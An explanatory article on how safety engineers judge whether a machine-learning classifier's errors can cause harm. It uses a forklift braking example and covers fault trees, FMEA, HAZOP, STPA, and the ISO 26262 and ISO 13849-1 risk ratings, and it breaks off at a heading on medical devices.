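# How safety engineers decide whether an AI misclassification in a machine leads to harm

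## What lies between a wrong classification and an injury

A learned classifier is software that uses patterns drawn from example data to assign labels such as "person", "box" or "clear floor" to what a sensor has recorded. Cars, warehouse trucks, aircraft and medical devices all use such software. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception built on machine learning will never be perfect and that designers have to plan for errors. Most errors hurt nobody. Safety engineers try to find out which ones can lead to injury or loss, how often they do, and what can prevent the harm.

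Suppose a forklift with a driver carries pallets through a warehouse at 12 km/h, or 3.3 metres per second. A forward camera feeds a classifier that checks for people ten times a second. When the classifier labels something ahead as a person, the forklift brakes without waiting for the driver. *Forklift safety* (2018), a guide from NT WorkSafe, the workplace regulator of Australia's Northern Territory, gives 7 to 8 metres as the typical stopping distance of a 2.5-tonne forklift at this speed on a dry, even floor. The forklift travels 5 of those metres while the driver reacts, so braking takes 2 to 3 metres.

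A person stands 30 metres down the aisle, but the classifier reports a clear floor for five seconds, during which the truck travels 17 metres. When the classifier reports the person, the truck is 13 metres away and needs at most 3 metres to stop.

On another trip, someone stands 6 metres ahead, and the classifier misses them in only one frame. The truck travels another third of a metre before braking, then stops more than 2 metres away from the person.

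On a later trip someone steps into the truck's path 8 metres ahead, and the classifier reports nothing for two seconds, while the truck travels 6.7 metres. The truck needs 2 to 3 metres to stop and has only 1.3 left, so if it slows evenly it hits the person at 7 to 9 km/h. A standard two-tonne forklift can weigh about five tonnes with a full load, according to NT WorkSafe, and can kill even at low speed. The classifier made the same kind of mistake in all three misses, but only this one is likely to injure anybody.

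### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery. The published edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). A draft revision (ISO, 2025) keeps the same core definitions and was still open for public comment in the summer of 2026, according to a notice from the German standards body (DIN, *Safety of machinery*, 2026).

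| Term | Meaning | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | An output of a learned system that differs from what is really there | The classifier labels a person as a box |
| False negative | A real object or condition that the system fails to report | A person stands in the aisle and the classifier reports clear floor |
| False positive | An object or condition that the system reports although it is not there | The classifier reports a person where a coat hangs on a rack |
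| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving mass of the truck |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | A person stands in the path of the moving truck |
| Harm | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | A broken leg |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely the truck is to hit someone, and how badly |
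| Safety function | A function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of harm | Automatic braking for people |

The hazard exists whenever the truck moves, however well the classifier works, so a misclassification is not itself a hazard. At most, it removes something that kept the hazard and the person apart. Usage varies, though. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, applies "hazard" to a condition of the whole system, such as a delivery robot going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The chapter stresses that even this condition is necessary but not sufficient for an accident.

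ISO counts only injury and damage to health as harm, but notes that the same process works for property and the environment. A wider definition that includes these is more useful where a machine can sink or burn with nobody near it.

Whether a classifier's errors matter for safety depends first on the function it serves. If a second classifier on the truck miscounted pallets for the stock records, someone would have to spend an afternoon recounting them. Automatic braking is a safety function because its failure immediately increases the risk in the aisle.

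### The chain from error to harm

Several things have to happen for the two-second miss to lead to an injury. The classifier's error has to last long enough to matter, and the machine has to act wrongly, or fail to act, because of it. A hazardous situation then has to arise or continue, and every remaining chance to avoid the harm has to fail.

How long an error must persist to cause harm depends largely on how the machine moves. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft system whose camera looks for No Entry signs during taxiing. The software confirms a sign when it detects one in enough of twelve successive images, in any order, so it can still confirm a sign that it misses in one image. Physical limits set the length of that window. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes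 slow the aircraft by at most 6 m/s², and the camera has to find the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.

The truck's classifier is likely to repeat a miss from one frame to the next, because frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same picture and, as Pai points out, a trained model that has stopped learning produces the same output for the same input every time. Whatever hid the person in the first frame, perhaps a crouching posture or a dark jacket against a dark rack, is probably still there in the twentieth. If the classifier missed a person in one frame out of a hundred and the frames were independent, twenty misses in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, but the real probability is much higher.

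Even a persistent error causes no injury unless it changes what the machine does. If the truck brakes for boxes the same way it brakes for people, it also stops for a person it misclassifies as a box. The same error is dangerous on a truck that drives right up to boxes to lift them.

Road-vehicle engineers describe this part of the chain as a weakness and a condition that activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that work as designed but are still not good enough.) The weakness has no effect on a straight road, but in a bend the radar detects the vehicle ahead late, so the car brakes late. Whether this is dangerous depends on the surrounding traffic. Similarly, the warehouse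 truck may fail to brake for a person behind a steel guard rail and drive past without hurting them.

Once a person is in the path, the outcome depends on what ISO calls the technical and human possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. The driver may look up and brake, the pedestrian may jump aside, or a contact bumper may cut the drive, but none of these is certain. WorkSafe Queensland's *Workers struck by forklifts in separate incidents* lists the truck's mast and load among the things that block a driver's view, and a dim aisle can hide a person from both the camera and the driver.

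A warning can also come when the machine is already too close to stop. Logistics Matters' *Assist solutions range expanded* (2026) describes a pedestrian camera, launched by the forklift maker Hyster in January 2026, that alerts the driver and has a range of up to 5 metres. At 6 km/h a forklift travels about 3 metres while the driver reacts and brakes, so the warning can come in time. At 12 km/h it travels the full 5 metres before the driver starts to brake.

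How serious the same error is also depends on which barriers remain. In Pai's example, the pilots watch for the signs and the camera only backs them up. Engineers therefore class the loss of the camera's alert as a minor failure and allow it a probability of up to one in a thousand per flight hour. If no pilot were watching, a missed sign would be much more serious.

ISO calls an incident that causes harm an accident and one that does not a near miss. The severity of an accident depends on the machine. Forklifts are heavy, and accidents with them can be fatal. Keeling (2026), speaking for the US workplace safety agency OSHA in *National Forklift Safety Day Remarks*, said that 84 US workers died in 2024 in incidents with forklifts and other powered industrial trucks. That figure covers all causes, so it doesn't show how often a camera error leads to a death.

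### False positives have chains of their own

Stopping for a person who is not there is mostly safe for an empty forklift at walking pace, but it may not be for one carrying a load. WorkSafe Queensland warns that a laden forklift cannot use its full braking capacity because the load will slide off or the truck will tip forwards. People have died when they jumped or fell from a tipping truck and it crushed them. A false positive can therefore cause sudden braking that tips the truck or drops the load, and the person at risk may be the driver.

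False alarms can also lead to injury more slowly, by changing how people use the machine. Each needless stop delays work, and ISO lists slowed production as a reason users defeat or circumvent safeguards. It tells designers to take that incentive into account when they estimate risk. If a shift supervisor switches off the automatic braking after the tenth stop for a hanging coat, it won't protect the next person in the aisle, however good the classifier is.

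*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Safety*, describes how users who get too many prompts ignore them or click them away. If a truck only warns its driver, enough false positives can therefore lead the driver to ignore a correct warning and not brake for a person in the way, the same result as a false negative.

Making the classifier report a person on weaker evidence reduces the number of people it misses but increases false detections. Whether this makes the truck safer depends on the chains of events that can lead from each kind of error to an injury.

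### Why accuracy is not a measure of safety

Accuracy is the share of a classifier's outputs that are right. The classifier was wrong on fifty frames for the distant person in the aisle, one frame in the single-frame miss, and twenty frames in the collision. The distant-person case is therefore the worst of the three by accuracy, even though the truck could stop with about 10 metres to spare.

Even very high accuracy does not rule out harm. In an eight-hour shift the truck's classifier processes 288,000 frames, and at 99.99 per cent accuracy about 29 of them are wrong. Those errors would probably go unnoticed if they were scattered through the shift, but 20 in a row at the wrong moment are enough to cause the collision. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a driverless train whose obstacle detector is also right 99.99 per cent of the time on average, yet consistently fails to detect wheelchair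 users.

Reliability concerns how often a component does its job correctly, while safety concerns whether the whole system prevents harm. *Safety* places accuracy under reliability, along with robustness, meaning that small changes in the input leave the output unchanged. It uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer. Similarly, a contact bumper on the forklift can reduce injuries without correcting any labels.

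Like accuracy, precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system reports) do not measure how much each error matters for safety. *EPSM* (2025) raises this objection, since a perception system that scores well may still make the misdetection that causes a severe accident. A large share of errors can be harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), one measure classed 70 to 84 per cent of missed objects as "safe". The effect of errors also depends on the situation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found that the same probability of perception failure reduced a car's safety more on the open road than at an intersection at high speed, but more at an intersection at low speed.

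*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely detection scores correlate with collisions in cars. It compares two wrong estimates of the position of a truck ahead. Both score the same on the usual measures of overlap and distance error, but one places the truck farther away than it is, so the car could drive into the back of it. The paper proposes a safety-oriented score that penalises this kind of error. In simulated driving, where the car reacted to what its detector reported, the collision rate had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the standard score (mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across object classes) and 0.93 with the safety-oriented score.

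The researchers designed the better-scoring measure themselves, and the collisions were simulated. A correlation of 0.70 is also well above zero, because a detector that makes fewer errors makes fewer that could do damage. Their later experiment is stronger evidence. Liao and colleagues retrained a driving model so that errors on the near side of an object counted for more. Averaged over ten training runs, the model's standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, while the collision rate of its planned paths fell by about 30 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent.

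### Who does the analysis, and when

The machine's designer is responsible for tracing errors through to their consequences. In ISO's usage, the designer can be the manufacturer, a supplier, the integrator who assembles the system, or a user who makes a change that affects safety. The work begins with hazard analysis, which the National Academies put first among the steps of a safety assessment, before specification and design. Engineers may reason forward from possible errors or backward from possible losses. ISO requires designers to update the information behind the assessment as the design develops and whenever the machine needs modification. Retraining the truck's classifier on new images can reasonably be considered such a modification, since the new version may detect the crouching worker the old one missed but miss someone else.

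## Tracing the chain from possible losses to classifier errors

Engineers can trace the chain from either end. Working downward, they start from an unacceptable loss, such as the truck running someone over, and keep asking what could cause it. This skips harmless errors, but a team can easily overlook a cause. Working upward, they take one possible error, such as a person labelled as a box, and follow its effects through the machine. This covers every error on the team's list, including harmless ones, but cannot find accidents that begin without an error.

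*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "error", "fault" and "failure" have different meanings in different standards. In the software vocabulary the paper uses, an error shows up as a fault, and a fault can produce a failure. An older model of dependable computing, which underlies many safety methods, puts the fault before the error. Readers of a safety analysis therefore have to check which order it uses.

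### Fault trees

A fault tree works downward. The engineer puts one loss or dangerous event at the top, writes the events that could cause it underneath, and joins them with logic gates. Under an AND gate all the events have to happen, while under an OR gate one is enough. The engineer breaks down each of those events in the same way and stops at "basic events", typically the failure of a single component. Part of a tree for the truck might look like this:

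- The truck hits a person (AND):
  - A person is in the truck's path.
  - The automatic braking does not stop the truck in time (OR):
    - The classifier misses the person for too long.
    - Dirt covers the camera lens.
    - Someone has switched the automatic braking off.
    - The brakes are worn.
  - The driver does not stop the truck in time.
  - The person does not get out of the way.

If the engineer knows how likely the basic events are, they can use the gates to calculate the probability of the top event. Suppose the automatic braking fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the driver fails to brake in one in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one encounter in 100,000. But a dim aisle can cause both failures at once. If the driver misses half of the people the automatic braking misses, both fail in one encounter in 2,000, fifty times as often. The tree looks the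 same in both cases, so the engineer has to notice the shared cause.

Engineers can also do the arithmetic in reverse. They set a tolerable probability for the top event and divide it among the basic events, which gives each component a limit to meet.

### Failure modes and guide words

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward. The engineer lists the ways in which each component can fail and writes down what each failure does, first nearby and then to the whole machine. For the truck's classifier, the list might begin like this:

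| What the classifier does | What the truck does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a person for one frame | Brakes a tenth of a second late | Usually none |
| Misses a person for two seconds | Keeps driving | Collision, unless the driver brakes or the person moves |
| Labels a person as a box | Brakes, or drives up to lift the "box" | None, or a collision |
| Reports a person where a coat hangs | Brakes hard | The load slides off or the truck tips |
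| Sends no output at all | Stops, or carries on as if the floor were clear | Delay, or driving without protection |

The last row is easy to forget, because a test of the classifier's accuracy only counts the outputs that it does send.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps a team think of such rows more systematically. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) trace the method to the chemical industry of the 1970s. A group of specialists divides the system into parts, called nodes, and states what each node or connection should do. They then combine the attributes of each node or connection with guide words such as "no", "more", "part of", "other than" and "late", and ask whether each resulting deviation could happen and what it would lead to.

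On the truck, the team might look at the connection from the classifier to the brake controller, which is meant to report every person ahead, and their distance, in time for the truck to stop. "No" means the classifier misses a person, "other than" means it reports a person as a box, and "as well as" means it reports a second person who is not there. "More", applied to distance, means it labels a person correctly but reports them as farther away than they are, so the truck brakes too late. A team that thought only about wrong labels could easily miss this last error.

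Qi and colleagues argue that a HAZOP of the whole machine is not enough when one of its parts has learned from data. In their system-level analysis of an underwater vehicle that has to find its dock, they could list misclassification as a cause of a crash, but there was no natural place to list the causes of the misclassification. They therefore ran separate studies of the development process and of the network's internal parts. The HAZOP guide word "less" might mean too little water in a pipe when applied to a chemical plant, and it means too little data in the study of the development process. They call a labelling mistake during development a "latent hazard" because it cannot hurt anyone until the finished model is part of a moving machine.

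### From a misclassified object to a lost safe distance

In a related study, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) carried the analysis from HAZOP through to a fault tree. They examined an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects assets such as oil pipelines and wind-farm power cables, simulating it as a small robot with eight thrusters and a stereo camera. Its object detector, a neural network called YOLOv3, had to recognise a docking cage and five other objects in a tank, including a pipe and an oil barrel.

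The researchers began with what the people involved want from a mission. A wind farm's owners care about their cables, and the inspection company also cares about its vehicle. The researchers drew up a list of mission properties from these interests, earlier publications and their own engineering experience. The vehicle should recognise every asset due for inspection, avoid collisions, keep a minimum safe distance from each recognised asset and dock safely.

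They then applied HAZOP to the data that flow between the vehicle's software modules. One flow runs from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. When they applied the guide word "wrong value" to this flow, they identified misclassification as a cause. The consequences they listed were erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, collision with assets and a failed inspection. They also listed mitigations, including acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. A mitigation can introduce new safety properties, so the researchers repeat the HAZOP after adding one.

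A row of a HAZOP table is hard to convert directly into a fault tree because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore add a step called hazard scenario modelling, in which they write out separate chains of events, each linking a cause to a consequence. The chain they publish starts with the misclassification of an asset, passes through three intermediate events as the error spreads through the vehicle's architecture, and ends with the loss of a safe distance. In that architecture, the planner computes way-points and a controller drives the thrusters towards them, so misclassifying an object can lead to the wrong way-points.

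Each chain then becomes one path in a fault tree, with the cause as a basic event at the bottom and the consequence as the top event. Where several chains lead to the same loss, the researchers join their intermediate events with gates that show whether one failure is enough to cause the loss or several must coincide. Once they have assigned probabilities to the events, they can test changes, find the events that matter most and retrain the classifier until the risk of the top event is tolerable.

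To finish the calculation, the researchers needed a target for the whole vehicle. They proposed the average performance of the human divers and remote operators who previously did such inspections, much as civil aviation used acceptable past accident rates as its benchmark. They set no figure because records of that performance are scarce, and they urged manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting them. Without a figure, the study's method can connect a classifier's errors to a loss but can't determine how many errors would be acceptable for this vehicle.

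At the bottom of the tree, Dong and colleagues measure the classifier by its probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, such as a camera image. I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x) is the operational profile, the mix of situations that the machine meets in real use, written as a probability density. An error on a common sort of image therefore raises λ more than an error on a rare one. The researchers note that only misclassifications with a bearing on safety should count towards the limit. In their example of traffic lights, reading red as green is a safety problem, while reading green as red affects only performance. (On the truck even a false stop can be dangerous, so an engineer would have to justify leaving it out.)

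The measure covers only labels. Dong and colleagues leave localisation, detection timing and object tracking for later work, so a pipe that is labelled correctly but located incorrectly would need its own basic event.

### What sets off the error

To prevent a classifier from missing a person, an engineer needs to know what caused the miss. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces such errors to an insufficiency in the trained classifier, perhaps caused by gaps in its training data. When a particular input exposes the insufficiency, the classifier produces an erroneous output. Post-processing, meaning later checks such as a comparison with a second calculation, may catch the error. If these checks do not compensate for it sufficiently, the system can take an unsafe action.

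Suppose the truck's training images include few people crouching. The gap has no effect until a worker squats to read a label on a low shelf and the classifier reports clear floor. The truck's software keeps a record of each person for a second after the last detection, which covers brief misses, but it has never detected this worker, so the truck drives on. An engineer could break this chain by adding pictures of crouching people, by fitting a sensor that does not depend on posture, or by slowing the truck in aisles with low shelves.

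The bow-tie diagram shows such measures together, and Burton's analysis loosely follows it. The engineer puts the loss of control in the middle, for instance "the truck approaches a person without braking", with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. Barriers on the left, such as better training data, prevent the event, while those on the right, such as the driver's foot on the brake and the contact bumper, limit the consequences. Burton adds factors that weaken the barriers. For example, pictures of a rare posture may be hard to obtain, and engineers may be unable to explain the model's errors well enough to design a check for them.

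ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is a specification for car makers that draws on the same ideas. It has clauses on a "cause-and-effect chain", on classes of root cause and on "error classification based on the safety impact". According to *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the safety testing company UL Solutions, developers use the chain to identify the root causes of an AI system's functional insufficiencies. They then use the causal model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk.

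In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) says the specification requires developers to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors". The phrase fits the idea that an error matters for what it contributes to harm.

However, ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover how to identify possible losses, because it leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the safety work on the whole vehicle (ISO, 2024). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has been given a method for doing this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand control back to a driver on request. A developer could therefore follow the causal model carefully and still start from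 an arbitrary error rate.

### When the classifier is right

All these chains begin with something going wrong in a component. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) also includes outputs that are accurate but still dangerous. It defines a hazard contribution mode as a way a learned component's output can put the wider system into a hazardous state. It distinguishes four modes by whether the output is accurate and whether the component is performing as its developers expected from validation.

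| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | Lane-keeping software correctly locates lane markings that are no longer valid, and the car follows them into the next lane |
| Expected with error | The software places the lane boundary farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft avoids a collision by banking left, as training rewarded, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
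| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

Every hazard contribution mode is dangerous by definition, unlike the failure modes in an FMEA, many of which are harmless. Hazard contribution modes also include outputs that satisfy every requirement on the component. Suppose the truck's specification allows an error of half a metre in its estimate of a person's distance, and the truck plans to stop 30 centimetres short of the person. An estimate 40 centimetres too long meets the specification, but the truck touches the person. Smith and colleagues therefore set the safety threshold separately from the accuracy limits and the requirement.

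Nancy Leveson makes a broader objection to methods that begin with failed components. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes fault trees and FMEA as products of a tradition, dating back to military technology of the 1940s, that explains an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors. That approach missed new kinds of hazard as machines grew more complex and came to contain software. In the early 2000s Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, which depends on how people, technology and surroundings interact, so that an accident can happen even when every component does its job.

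Leveson and Thomas built a method on this idea, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, which the analyst repeats as the design changes.

1. The analyst names the losses, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of what the designers can control. For the truck, a loss is an injured worker. One hazard is a truck moving towards a person within its stopping distance, and another is a truck that tips or sheds its load. The boundary might take in the aisles and the drivers' rules but leave out the public road.
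2. The analyst draws who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The shift supervisor instructs the driver and can switch off the automatic braking. The driver and the brake controller both act on the truck, one relying mainly on sight and the other on the classifier.
3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out or to mistime it. One unsafe control action is that the brake controller does not brake while a person is in the path. Another is that it brakes at full force while the truck carries a load.
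4. The analyst looks for circumstances that could produce each unsafe action. The controller may have a wrong picture of the aisle because the classifier missed someone. It may also have no way of knowing that the truck is loaded.

The missing load information provides a test case for the dispute. A worker steps into the aisle, the classifier immediately reports a person, and the controller applies full braking, as its designers intended. The load slides off, or the truck tips and crushes the driver, even though the classifier was right and nothing broke.

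An FMEA of the classifier has no row for this accident, since correctly detecting a person is not a failure. An engineer might still find it by chance through the row about the coat, because a false detection causes the same hard braking. The fault tree above also misses it, because its top event is a collision with a person. A second tree, with "the truck tips or sheds its load" at the top, could include it by joining "full braking" and "load on the forks" under an AND gate, since neither event has to be a failure. In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "more" to braking force could also lead the team to this accident.

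So Leveson's objection is strong against an analysis that starts from a list of component failures, but weaker against a fault tree that also includes events that aren't failures. STPA has the advantage of requiring the analyst to consider when braking itself is dangerous, but its four steps don't produce a probability. An engineer who wants to know how often the truck will shed its load still has to estimate how often it brakes hard while loaded, and a fault tree is a convenient way to do that.

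Similarly, in the aircraft example, banking left is a reasonable way to avoid a collision if the analyst considers only one aircraft. The danger appears only when the analyst considers both aircraft and the rules of the air together. Like the truck's lost load, the example is invented, and it shows that such accidents are possible but not how common they are.

Many engineers combine the methods. Smith and colleagues intend their modes for use alongside FMEA, and Dong and colleagues argue that a credible safety case needs several kinds of analysis. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes an STPA example. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) list fault trees, FMEA, STPA and HAZOP among the recommended ways to analyse an AI model. They also call for downward and upward analysis together with tests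 in realistic scenarios.

One example is a feature that lets a driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The driver may not know which conditions the feature needs, so a false positive about the road becomes dangerous through a choice that seems sensible to the driver. An analysis that ended with the software's mistake would miss the driver's part in the accident.

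### How the tracing goes wrong

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right situation. A team that has never seen a worker lie on the floor to free a jammed pallet may never ask whether the classifier recognises a person lying down. Dong and colleagues warn that analysts who lack engineering experience or data may do the work inadequately. The team can't rely on good test scores to find the gap either, as the example of the pedestrian in dark clothes shows. Smith and colleagues expect better data and testing to deal with many foreseeable dangers, but for unexpected outputs they rely more on detection and recovery while the machine is running.

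An analyst can also stop too early, at the model's output, which alone doesn't show whether the machine will act correctly. Hawkins describes a driving system that stores detected objects in a database of limited size, so the software has to merge some objects and discard others. A stop sign that the detector recognised perfectly could be lost at that stage. Later stages can also make up for a bad output, because the car receives many images of each sign as it approaches, and the component that decides whether to stop can wait for more evidence.

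Treating each frame as a separate event causes a subtler mistake. The measure λ used by Dong and colleagues assumes that successive inputs are independent, which the truck's frames are not. Hawkins's example starts from the number of stop signs that a car may miss in 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the detector find signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. A detector could average 95 per cent by missing each sign in about one frame in twenty, which would still let the car stop every time, or by missing one sign in twenty in all of its frames, in which case the car would drive past that sign.

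Burton therefore suggests that requirements can limit the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) builds time into the fault tree by using patterns of events over time as its nodes. For the truck, the basic event should be a miss that lasts until the truck can no longer stop in time. If someone steps out 8 metres ahead of a truck that needs 2 to 3 metres to brake, the miss would have to last 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, or 15 to 18 consecutive frames.

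## Rating the situation in which the error happens

The limit of 15 to 18 missed frames applies to one truck at one speed, with a person 8 metres ahead. At 4 km/h, the same truck covers only 2 metres during an 18-frame miss and then stops within about a third of a metre, more than 5 metres short of the person. But if the truck is moving at the original speed and needs 5 metres to stop because it has to brake gently to keep its pallets on the forks, the classifier has only 0.9 seconds to detect the person. A crowd doesn't change these figures, but people step out in front of the truck more often.

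Engineers rate an error together with the situation in which it happens. Three international standards describe how to do this for cars, industrial machines and medical devices. All three combine the severity of the harm with its likelihood, but they divide the likelihood into different factors.

| Standard | Severity | How often the situation arises | Whether harm follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
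| ISO 26262, road vehicles | S0 to S3 | Exposure, E0 to E4 | Controllability, C0 to C3 | QM, or level A to D |
| ISO 13849-1, machine controls | S1 or S2 | Frequency or duration of exposure, F1 or F2 | Possibility of avoidance, P1 or P2 | Required performance level, a to e |
| ISO 14971, medical devices | Levels that the manufacturer defines | P1, the probability of a hazardous situation | P2, the probability that it leads to harm | A risk that the manufacturer compares with its own limits |

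In the last two rows, the symbols P1 and P2 stand for two grades of avoidance in the machinery standard but two probabilities in the medical standard.

### Cars

In ISO 26262, higher numbers are worse. S3 means the most severe injuries, E4 the most common situations and C3 the situations that people are least able to control. The three classes together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes this level as the degree of rigour that developers must apply, for instance in testing and documentation. D is the strictest level and A the least strict, while QM ("quality management") means that the part needs no special safety management. S3, E4 and C3 give D. Each step down in any of the three classes lowers the result by one level, until it reaches QM.

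Suppose a car's camera software fails to report a pedestrian in the lane ahead. For a busy town street, an engineer might choose S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. On a motorway the injuries would be at least as bad, but people seldom walk there, so the engineer might choose E2, which would give B. In a car park at walking pace, S1, E4 and C2 would give A.

Speed alone can change the severity class. For belted front-seat occupants of a car that rear-ends another vehicle, one statistical injury model suggests S0 for impacts up to about 19 km/h and S3 above 37 km/h. These limits would be far too high for pedestrians.

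The engineer assumes that the classifier has made the error and rates what could follow, so none of the three classes includes the probability of the error. The engineer then uses the result to decide how much work must go into preventing the error.

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, as Salay and colleagues point out. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, also uses severity, exposure and controllability classes, but for systems that work as designed. It requires engineers to look for the causes of a hazard, even if exposure is low, unless its severity is S0 or its controllability is C0.

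The rating scheme is in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a part of ISO 26262. The second edition is still in force, but a revision has begun. Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028.

### The machinery risk graph

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions, such as automatic braking. The current edition is the fourth, from 2023. An annex contains the risk graph, a decision tree in which three choices determine the required performance level. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains how to make each choice.

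- **Severity.** S1 is an injury that normally heals, and S2 is one that normally does not, or death. As a rule of thumb, an injury that keeps someone off work for more than two days counts as S2.
- **Exposure.** F2 applies if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise the designer chooses F1.
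- **Avoidance.** P1 means that a person can avoid the harm under certain conditions, and P2 that this is scarcely possible.

Certifico, a website on product safety, shows the levels at the ends of the branches:

| | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, low exposure (S1, F1) | a | b |
| Slight injury, high exposure (S1, F2) | b | c |
| Serious injury, low exposure (S2, F1) | c | d |
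| Serious injury, high exposure (S2, F2) | d | e |

Level e is the strictest. According to a chart from Pilz, a maker of safety controls, level d allows up to one dangerous failure per million operating hours, and level e allows fewer than one per ten million.

These rates describe the control system and cannot be converted directly into a number of people a classifier may miss. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

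### The same truck in an aisle and in a loading bay

Suppose the forklift drives at 12 km/h in two places. One is a fenced aisle, which workers enter through a gate twice in an eight-hour shift, for about two minutes each time. The other is a loading bay where thirty people work on foot, and each person crosses the forklift's path about once every five hours.

The designer rates the risk as if the truck had no automatic braking, since the rating is meant to show how good the braking has to be. The truck can kill someone, so severity is S2 in both places.

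Workers are in the aisle for four minutes per shift, well below the limit of 24 minutes, so the designer rates exposure there as F1. The bay is rated F2 because someone crosses it every ten minutes on average. Each worker crosses only rarely, but Hauke and colleagues require designers to treat many people taking turns the same as one person who is often exposed.

The standard lists five factors for avoidance: the user's skill, the speed of the hazard, the room to escape, the chance of noticing the danger and the complexity of the work. The designer grades each from A (favourable) to C, except skill and complexity, which can only be A or B. A single C or three Bs point to P2. If there is no C and at most one B, the designer chooses P1. Any other combination needs an individual judgement.

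Any speed above 1 metre per second gets a C, and the truck travels at 3.3 metres per second. The aisle gets a second C if the fence leaves no room to step aside. Both places therefore get P2.

| | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced aisle | S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| Shared loading bay | S2 | F2 | P2 | e |

The fence lowers the required level because it keeps people out, even though it makes escape harder for anyone inside. If a stocktaker started spending 30 minutes of every shift in the aisle while the truck was running, exposure would rise to F2 and the aisle would need level e as well, with no change to the truck or its classifier.

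A slower truck could lower the level in the bay. If its motor could not drive it faster than 0.9 metres per second, it would get a B for speed. If the other four factors were all A, the designer could choose P1 and reach level d. If the work in the bay were also complex, with several movements at once, there would be two Bs and the designer would have to judge the case individually.

A speed limit in the truck's ordinary control software would not justify the better grade, because the software could fail. But Hauke and colleagues let designers rely on protective measures that are independent of that control system, such as a fence or a separate safety function.

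The grade for the speed factor is debatable, because the standard grades it by time as well as by speed. Less than one second before the hazard arrives is a C, and three seconds or more is an A. The truck's speed is a C, but someone 30 metres down the aisle has nine seconds, which is an A. The cautious choice is C, the worse grade, because the next person may be just around a corner, 3 metres away.

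Designers use the risk graph only where no standard for that kind of machine already sets the performance level. Driverless trucks have such a standard, and Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) describes how it sets performance levels for functions such as detecting people. ISO (2023) also states that the condition of the operating zone has a significant effect on the trucks' safe operation.

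### Two probabilities for a medical device

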